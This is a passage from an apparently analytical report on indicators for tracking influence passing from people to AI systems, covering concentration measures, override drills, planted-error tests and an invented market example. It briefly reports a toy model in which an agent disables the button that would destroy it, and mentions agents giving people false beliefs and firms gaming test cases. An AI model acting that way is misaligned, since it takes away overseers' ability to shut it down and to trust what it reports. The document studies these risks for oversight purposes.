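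The other obvious reply is to let AI check AI. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence when the systems share blind spots, the same difficulty that correlated errors cause for Belgaid's farms. Suppose one model makes errors in 1% of cases and a second model misses a tenth of them. If the second model's misses are independent of the kind of error, undetected errors remain in 0.1% of cases. If it can't detect half of the errors and misses a tenth of the rest, they remain in 0.55%. Some checks avoid this problem by not relying on a model's judgement. A program that verifies a formal proof, for example, applies fixed rules at little cost, so verification is not always as expensive as the theory assumes.

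The widening gap is a prediction of their model and has not been measured. A firm could measure its own gap by recording each quarter how many decisions its agents make, how many hours people spend checking them, and what fraction of planted errors those people catch. If the number of decisions grows and the catch rate doesn't fall, the firm's checking has kept pace with its agents.

### Which series could show influence moving

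A rise in any of these figures has at least one harmless explanation, but some leave much more room for one than others do.

| Series | What a change can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | Income moving from workers to owners | Whether AI caused it, and whether owners still direct what they own |
| AI investment | Expected use of AI | Whether anyone delegates anything |
| Share of code AI wrote | Use of AI | Who decided what to build |
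| Share of research AI led | Delegation, if independent raters agree | Whether supervisors could change course |
| Spending without approval | Delegation of real commitments | Whether owners set limits and can withdraw them |
| Predictions of the system's choices | People losing their understanding of it | Whether they can change what it does |
| Catch rate on planted errors | Approval becoming a formality | Unexpected errors, and slow or frightened institutions |

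Only the last four measures could reveal influence passing from people to AI systems, and no official statistical series in this section supplies them. The catch rate is the strongest of the four because it tests whether people intervene when they should. If it fell while unapproved spending rose, it would be hard to argue that people were merely using a better tool.

The labour share is still worth following because it roughly measures how much institutions depend on human work, which Kulveit and colleagues argue is partly why institutions serve people. American businesses still pay workers more than half of the value of what they produce, which suggests they depend heavily on people. If the share fell to 20%, institutions would have a much weaker reason to keep serving people, even if every owner still gave the orders.

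## A set of indicators and how to test it

No official statistics measure how much influence passes from people to AI systems, so anyone trying to detect this shift must first decide what to count. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. They do not say how high any of these figures would have to be before people should worry.

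All three describe how much AI does, so they come closest to measuring delegation. But they would look the same whether a thousand firms relied on a thousand different models or on one. The measure of corporate decisions also needs clear definitions. Suppose an AI system compares 40 factory sites and a board chooses between the two it recommends. One rater could credit the board with the decision, and another could say the system made most of it by ruling out 38 sites. Raters would agree more often if they had a rule, such as counting a decision as the AI's when the company followed the system's first recommendation and nobody examined an alternative.

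Gondauri and Batiashvili distinguish between using AI in at least one part of a business, building it into recurring processes that people still control, and delegating some of the work to it. Official statistics mostly record the first. In the European Union, the share of enterprises using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, but a firm can count towards that figure because one department summarises reports with a chatbot. To measure delegation, Gondauri and Batiashvili suggest recording how often people review AI-assisted decisions, how often they override them, and how often someone later reverses an automated decision. These figures are hard to interpret alone. Staff may rarely override a system because it is reliable or because they have stopped checking it.

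Usage data can provide another kind of indicator. *Who's in Charge?* analyses real conversations with AI assistants and finds some users who treat the AI as an authority and others who seem to follow AI-written scripts for personal decisions word for word. In data from user feedback, conversations that could disempower the user became more common over time. The cause is uncertain, and the trend could reflect a change in who leaves feedback.

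*Tracking AI Influence* is a public dashboard that gathers indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society, along with related news. A dashboard like this needs a baseline for each figure, because almost every measure of AI activity rises as AI spreads. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) offers a way to check a set of indicators for gaps. It treats some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises, and divides power into economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical kinds. Kulveit and colleagues' three measures cover economic power fairly well but capture little of who shapes what people know and believe. If AI is treated as a separate actor, a statistician could easily count the same earnings twice, once for the agent and once for the enterprise that runs it.

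### People's power in bits

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to measure the power of a whole population directly. They designed the measure as a goal for AI agents to pursue, but it could in principle serve as an indicator too. A goal is any condition that a person might want the world to be in. For each possible goal, the measure takes the probability that the person will attain it, reduced a little for delay. If these values are c₁, c₂ and so on, the person's power in bits is

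I = log₂(c₁² + c₂² + …)

Suppose a purchasing manager's AI agent always chooses whichever of eight suppliers she names. Ignoring delay, she has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. If the agent follows her instruction only half the time, the sum is 8 × 0.5² = 2, and she has 1 bit, the same as if she could reliably choose between two suppliers.

The formula follows from a list of axioms, which are conditions that Heitzig and Potham think any reasonable measure should meet. In plain words, the main ones are these:

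- Only how attainable the goals are matters, not which goals they are.
- Adding an impossible goal changes nothing.
- One goal that a person can surely attain is worth more than two with an even chance each.
- Delaying every goal equally does not change which of two situations gives more power.
- Power in unrelated parts of life adds up. A choice of eight jobs (3 bits) and four flats (2 bits) gives 32 combinations, or 5 bits.

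These axioms, together with some technical conditions, require a logarithm of a sum of powers, with an exponent above 1. Heitzig and Potham argue for an exponent of 2.

To add up people, they require that everyone counts equally, that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total, and that adding an all-powerful person leaves it unchanged. In the simplest version, the total is

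P = −log₂(2^(−I₁) + 2^(−I₂) + …)

Two people with 3 bits each have a total of 2 bits. If one has 6 bits and the other has none, the total is slightly below zero and can't rise above zero however powerful the first person becomes. A parameter that multiplies each I in the formula strengthens this protection for the person with less power. With the parameter at 5, no gains by 31 people who start with 1 bit each can make up for one person's loss of their last bit. Heitzig and Potham admit that this may seem extreme and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. A further step combines the totals over time and across uncertain futures.

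This approach allows everyone to gain power at once, so it avoids the main weakness of market shares as a measure of influence. It also accounts for the fact that a very long menu can reduce a person's power if it makes them choose wrongly more often, which a count of options would miss.

However, it has serious problems as an indicator. Calculating it exactly requires modeling everything that could happen and how people would behave, which is feasible only for toy examples. Heitzig and Potham plan to develop methods for larger cases. The total also depends on the number of people. If a population doubles and everyone has as much power as before, P falls by one bit, so a comparison between years would have to correct for population.

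A more basic problem is that P can rise even when AI systems gain more power than people do. Heitzig and Potham give the example of an AI that does research and reports all its findings, some of which only the AI can understand and use. They also expect that an agent pursuing their measure might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped those people coordinate. In one of their toy models, the agent usually lets a person pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because the person would then permanently lose its help. A high P would therefore not guarantee that people could get rid of the system.

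A firm could still use the individual formula on a small scale. It could ask the manager to try to get each of eight suppliers chosen in a test version of the purchasing system, and count how often she succeeds. If she succeeded 90% of the time with each supplier, she would have 2.7 bits. A fall to 1 bit after an update would be a clear warning.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures the effect of AI advice on one person. Its index is what the person could have achieved without the advice minus what they can expect to achieve with it, judged by their original goals. A randomised trial could estimate this difference. The index leaves out advice that changes what people want. Sienicki and Sienicki propose a score from 0 to 1 for human agency, but it does not show how influence is distributed among people. They point out that a low score describes only the present.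 Disempowerment is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence, so a useful set of indicators has to test whether they can take back control of decisions.

### Nine indicators

The first two indicators below cover compute, the next three cover capital, and the last four cover influence. Each is defined so that a rise is worrying.

| Indicator | Formula | Data source and frequency | What it measures |
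|---|---|---|---|
| Chip ownership | Sum of squared owners' shares of H100-equivalents | Chip sales and company accounts, quarterly | Firm concentration |
| Chip time assigned by agents | Chip-hours assigned without human approval ÷ all chip-hours | Data-centre logs, monthly | Delegation |
| Seller concentration | Sum of squared sellers' shares of orders | Order or payment records, quarterly | Firm concentration |
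| Markup | (Price − cost of one more unit) ÷ cost of one more unit | Price reports and cost data, monthly | Market power that firm concentration can miss |
| Unapproved spending | Money agents commit without approval ÷ all spending | Company payment systems, quarterly | Delegation |
| Shared-model concentration | Sum of squared shares of all decisions, by value, that each model settles | Model providers' reports and company surveys, quarterly | Shared-model concentration |
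| Excess similarity | (A − B) ÷ (1 − B), explained below | Standard test cases, twice a year and after major model updates | Shared-model concentration in practice |
| Major decisions settled by AI | Sampled decisions settled by AI ÷ all sampled decisions | Board papers and interviews, yearly | Delegation |
| Failed overrides | 1 − (successful attempts to overrule a system ÷ all attempts) | Company logs and unannounced drills, quarterly | Delegation that people can't reverse |

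Every one of them can rise for harmless reasons, and a firm that wanted to look better could manipulate any of them.

| Indicator | Innocent explanation for a rise | How a firm could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip ownership | One owner's new data centre opened before its rivals' did | Hold chips through leasing companies |
| Chip time assigned by agents | The company relabelled ordinary scheduling software as an agent | Have a person approve jobs in bulk |
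| Seller concentration | One seller became cheaper or better | Trade under several names |
| Markup | Costs fell or quality improved | Move costs between subsidiaries |
| Unapproved spending | The firm raised its limit for routine purchases | Let a script click "approve" |
| Shared-model concentration | A better model won customers | Sell one model under several brand names |
| Excess similarity | The AI systems all noticed a defect that people missed | Train models to vary their answers on known test cases |
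| Major decisions settled by AI | More routine decisions entered the sample | Have managers write up the AI's advice as their own |
| Failed overrides | Staff now need to overrule only the hardest cases | Discourage attempts that are likely to fail |

Measuring excess similarity requires a comparison group, because careful buyers often agree when one offer is clearly the best. A researcher would send the same hundred hypothetical purchases to many firms. The fraction of pairs of firms that make the same choice is A when AI systems choose and B when people choose. Excess similarity is (A − B) ÷ (1 − B), so if A is 0.64 and B is 0.40, it is 0.24 ÷ 0.60 = 0.40. This test works even if the vendors refuse to disclose which models they use.

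The override measure is easy to misread if it includes only the attempts that staff happen to make. Suppose staff try to overrule a system 100 times in a quarter and succeed 80 times. They learn which attempts are hopeless and stop making them. In the same quarter a year later, they try only 20 times and succeed 18 times. The failure rate has fallen from 20% to 10%, though staff now change far fewer decisions. Drills avoid this problem by fixing the number and difficulty of the attempts. They also complement planted-error tests, which show whether reviewers notice a mistake but not necessarily whether they can stop it.

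None of the indicators measures influence over culture or belief. Usage studies may eventually measure part of it, but it is hard to tell what share of a person's opinions came from an AI system.

### From a rising figure to a cause

An investigator should choose the market and the denominator before looking at the trend, because choosing them afterwards could make the same data look much more or less alarming. Gondauri and Batiashvili do this explicitly when they compare private AI investment in the three leading countries. In 2024, the United States invested $109.1 billion, China $9.3 billion and the United Kingdom $4.5 billion. These figures give an HHI of 0.80, which they say applies only to those three countries. If twenty other countries had invested $1.5 billion each, including them would lower the HHI to 0.52.

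The investigator next compares the figure with a baseline model that has the same number of buyers and sellers. For a trend, a sensible baseline starts from last year's market shares and changes them at random. The investigator then compares the rise with the size of past revisions. Epoch's revision of its chip data, for example, was half as large as the rise it had measured. If early figures often change by that much, it is better to wait another quarter than to announce a trend.

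One indicator that passes these tests is still weak evidence. Suppose an investigator follows four indicators, each with a 10% chance of a false signal in any quarter and a 60% chance of detecting a real shift. If their errors are independent, the number of signals required for an alarm makes a large difference:

| Signals required | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of missing a real shift |
|---|---|---|
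| At least one | 34% | 3% |
| At least two | 5% | 18% |

The figures for two signals hold only if the indicators are independent. Seller HHI and the top-three share are not independent, because an error in the order records would affect both. It is better to combine records from different sources, such as orders, model providers' reports and drills.

Even a false-alarm rate of 5% can produce more false alarms than correct ones when real shifts are rare. If a regulator watches 100 markets and two of them are shifting, it should expect about five false alarms and one or two correct ones. It therefore has to look for a cause before acting. The best test is to change the suspected cause for a random half of the firms. Developers could help by releasing a model update to randomly chosen customers first. Outages can also provide evidence. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of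 Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) cites work by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that found robust associations between ChatGPT outages and the volume and volatility of trading. When one developer has an outage, similar firms that use other suppliers can serve as a comparison group.

### Three invented markets

The numbers in this example are invented. A regulator follows three markets: packaging, cleaning supplies and spare parts. Each has 400 buyers, who sign one contract a year, and 21 sellers. The regulator counts every contract, including those that people negotiate. In the first year, people make all the decisions. One seller in each market has 80 contracts, four have 40 each and sixteen have 10 each, so the HHI over sellers is 0.090.

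If every buyer picked a seller at random the next year, with chances proportional to the previous year's shares, the HHI would average 0.092 and fall between about 0.080 and 0.105 in 95% of cases. Late contracts have changed the first published HHI by at most 0.015. The regulator therefore sets its alarm level at 0.12, which is high enough to allow for both chance and a late revision. It also sets levels for three other indicators and decides to investigate if at least two of the four exceed their levels.

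During the second year, AI agents take over 60% of the purchases in each market.

| Indicator | Alarm level | Packaging | Cleaning supplies | Spare parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller HHI | 0.12 | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.091 |
| Shared-model HHI | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Excess similarity | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Failed overrides (40 drills) | 20% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Signals | 2 needed | 4 | 2 | 1 |

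In packaging, the leading seller now has 144 contracts. Its share has stayed at 20% among the 160 firms where people still choose, but is 47% among the 240 firms with agents. The regulator arranges for a random half of those 240 firms to use a different model for their next contract. The leader's share falls to 22% in that half and stays at 47% in the other, a gap far larger than chance would produce. The shared model therefore caused most of the shift. The regulator can look for a remedy, such as disclosing remaining capacity, which spread orders out in the freight experiment.

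The cleaning supplies market is a false alarm. Firms adopted the same popular agents, which raised the shared-model figure, and the leading seller grew to 144 contracts. But its share is 36% whether a person or an agent chooses, and switching models makes no difference. The seller had opened a new factory and cut its prices by 15%. The investigation cost money and found ordinary competition, though the firms do depend on a few models, which may matter later.

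The regulator misses the problem in the spare-parts market. Four vendors' agents each handle 15% of all purchases, so the reported HHI over models is 4 × 0.15² = 0.09. All four vendors have adapted the same open-weight model, so the true figure is 0.6² = 0.36. The agents prefer the same sellers, but seller concentration hardly changes because those sellers soon run out of capacity and the remaining orders go elsewhere. Only excess similarity exceeds its alarm level. Six months later, the agents all misread a new safety certificate and reject the same reliable sellers in the same week.

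The rule that prevents false alarms caused this miss. The regulator could keep the rule for full investigations and also ask a quick follow-up question when a single indicator is very high. Here it could have asked the four vendors which underlying model they used.

### Why merger thresholds do not carry over

Competition authorities already have official HHI thresholds that would be convenient to borrow. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* calls a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800 on the 10,000-point scale, or 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. It treats an increase of more than 100 points, or 0.01, as significant.

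These numbers are policy choices that have changed over time. According to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*, the 1,800 threshold applied from 1982 to 2010. The next guidelines raised the threshold for a highly concentrated market to 2,500 and presumed harm only when a merger in such a market added more than 200 points. The 2023 guidelines returned to 1,800 and 100. A market with a constant HHI of 2,000 would have changed category twice.

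The thresholds are also meant for mergers, which are easier to identify than gradual trends. A merger combines two known companies on a known date and raises the HHI by twice the product of their shares. If two sellers with 10% each merged, the HHI would rise by 0.02, or 200 points, and the merger would clearly be the cause. A gradual trend has no such event to explain it, so the increase could be due to chance. In the invented packaging market, chance alone would raise the HHI by more than 100 points in about one year in eight. A regulator that applied the merger rule to every annual change would spend much of its time investigating random variation.

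For AI models, the 1,800 threshold would usually be too low. Five models with equal shares have an HHI of 2,000, so any market with five models or fewer would count as highly concentrated from the start. The threshold can also be too high. The packaging market ended with an HHI of 1,616, even though one shared model had moved a large part of its orders. HHI can also stay the same while sellers' pricing programs learn not to undercut one another.

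Merger authorities use thresholds to decide which deals to presume harmful, and they also consider evidence about the particular companies. Authorities could use AI indicators similarly, as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of harm. But they would have to set the thresholds for each market from its baselines and past errors.

The European Commission is also updating its merger guidelines after about twenty years, partly because of digitalisation. Reed Smith's *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU's draft merger guidelines* explains that the draft uses the same share and HHI thresholds for every type of merger and drops a safe harbour for companies with market shares up to 30% in mergers between firms that don't compete directly. That could matter, for example, if a cloud company bought a model developer. The final version was due by the end of 2026,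 according to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*. The new thresholds will still apply only to mergers, so they won't cover a thousand firms separately choosing the same model.

### Labels for algorithms and agents

Financial regulation offers the closest precedent for the records these indicators need. Since January 2018, European rules have required investment firms to record a code for the algorithm that makes or carries out an investment decision. Regulators can use the codes to distinguish a person's decision from an algorithm's and to follow one algorithm across many trades. The London message log from 2015 predates this requirement.

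But each firm assigns its own codes, so the records don't show when firms use the same model. To make shared-model concentration measurable, the rule would have to require a second field for the underlying model and its version, with each model named the same way in every firm's records. The rule would also have to define when a modified model counts as a new one. The Financial Stability Board reports that some financial firms call a purchased model "third-party" after modifying it, while others call it "internally developed".

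Proposed identifiers for AI agents would extend this idea beyond finance. An agent placing an order or signing a contract would attach a label that identifies the agent and someone responsible for it. A platform could then count how many purchases came from agents and how many of those agents ran on each model. People could remove or forge labels unless a trusted service checked them, and agents using an ordinary web browser could easily avoid the system. Labels would probably work best where the other party has a reason to demand them, as a bank does before it pays out money.

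If sellers could see from a label which model was shopping, they could exploit that model's known biases. A permanent identifier would also let them follow one person's purchases across shops. It would be safer to send the model's name to a regulator or statistical office and give the seller only confirmation that somebody is responsible for the agent. Because millions of users share a model name, it reveals little about any one of them.

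### What model providers could report

Model providers already hold much of the information needed to measure shared-model concentration. They could report total usage each quarter by model version and industry without naming customers. Companies that resell access to another developer's model would have to name that model, and the statistical office would have to count each use only once.

The reports would have two large gaps. First, a provider knows how many requests a customer sends but seldom knows whether a request decided a million-dollar order or corrected grammar. The statistical office would need to survey customers to convert counts of requests into counts of decisions. Second, providers can't count the use of open-weight models that customers run on their own computers. Surveys could cover some of this use, and measuring excess similarity could reveal dependence that the surveys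 miss.

Financial authorities have started to collect data of this kind. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national authorities, suggests counting how many institutions use each of the most common pre-trained models, how many critical services depend on one provider, and how far firms rely on automated decisions. It divides indicators into direct ones and proxies, which measure something related that is easier to observe, such as patents or job advertisements. Only proxies exist so far for correlated behaviour in markets. Counting institutions is a sensible start, but it gives a small lender the same weight as a global bank.

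Progress in collecting AI data is slow. The board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses. Fewer than half of the respondents collected AI data every year, and none did so more often. Most collections were voluntary, so the firms that answer may differ from those that don't. A developer could also release several models between two annual surveys, and a regulator would then see their combined effect without being able to separate the effect of each release.

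### Cost, privacy and commercial secrecy

Sampling would keep the cost down, since a statistical office needs only about 400 randomly chosen decisions to estimate what share of all decisions AI settles, give or take five percentage points. It is harder to make the sample represent the industry and to find raters who can understand each decision. One authority in the board's survey had a very high response rate, which it attributed to asking simple questions. Several others suggested asking only the few most important questions and sharing the answers among regulators, so that firms don't have to supply the same data twice.

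Aggregated figures protect most personal information, but they don't always protect companies' confidential data. Suppose three model providers have 50, 30 and 20% of a market, and the government publishes only the HHI of 0.38. The largest provider knows its own share, so it can calculate that its rivals' shares add up to 0.50 and their squares to 0.13, and from these it can work out the exact shares of 0.30 and 0.20. Market shares are hardest to keep secret in the concentrated markets that the public most needs to know about. Publishing a range, such as 0.35 to 0.45, or delaying publication by a year would reduce the problem. The exact figures could still go to a regulator that must keep them confidential.

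Firms also have good reasons not to disclose their instructions to agents, spending limits or the results of failed overrides. Competitors could learn from this information, and attackers could use it to find weak points. If every failed drill led to a fine, firms would run easier drills. Regulators could therefore leave the detailed logs with the firm, choose the test cases themselves and keep them secret, and send an outside auditor to confirm the results. This costs more than a questionnaire but requires firms to disclose less information.

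The burden on an organisation should depend on what could go wrong. A bakery that lets an agent order flour needs no official identifier, but for a bank, a port or a data centre, quarterly drills cost little compared with the damage from a system that nobody can overrule. For the economy as a whole, a government could begin with usage totals from the largest model providers and a standard set of test cases for their models, since both involve only a few companies. If the totals showed that an industry relied on two or three models and the test cases showed that those models usually agreed, the government would have a reason to pay for the more expensive records in that industry.
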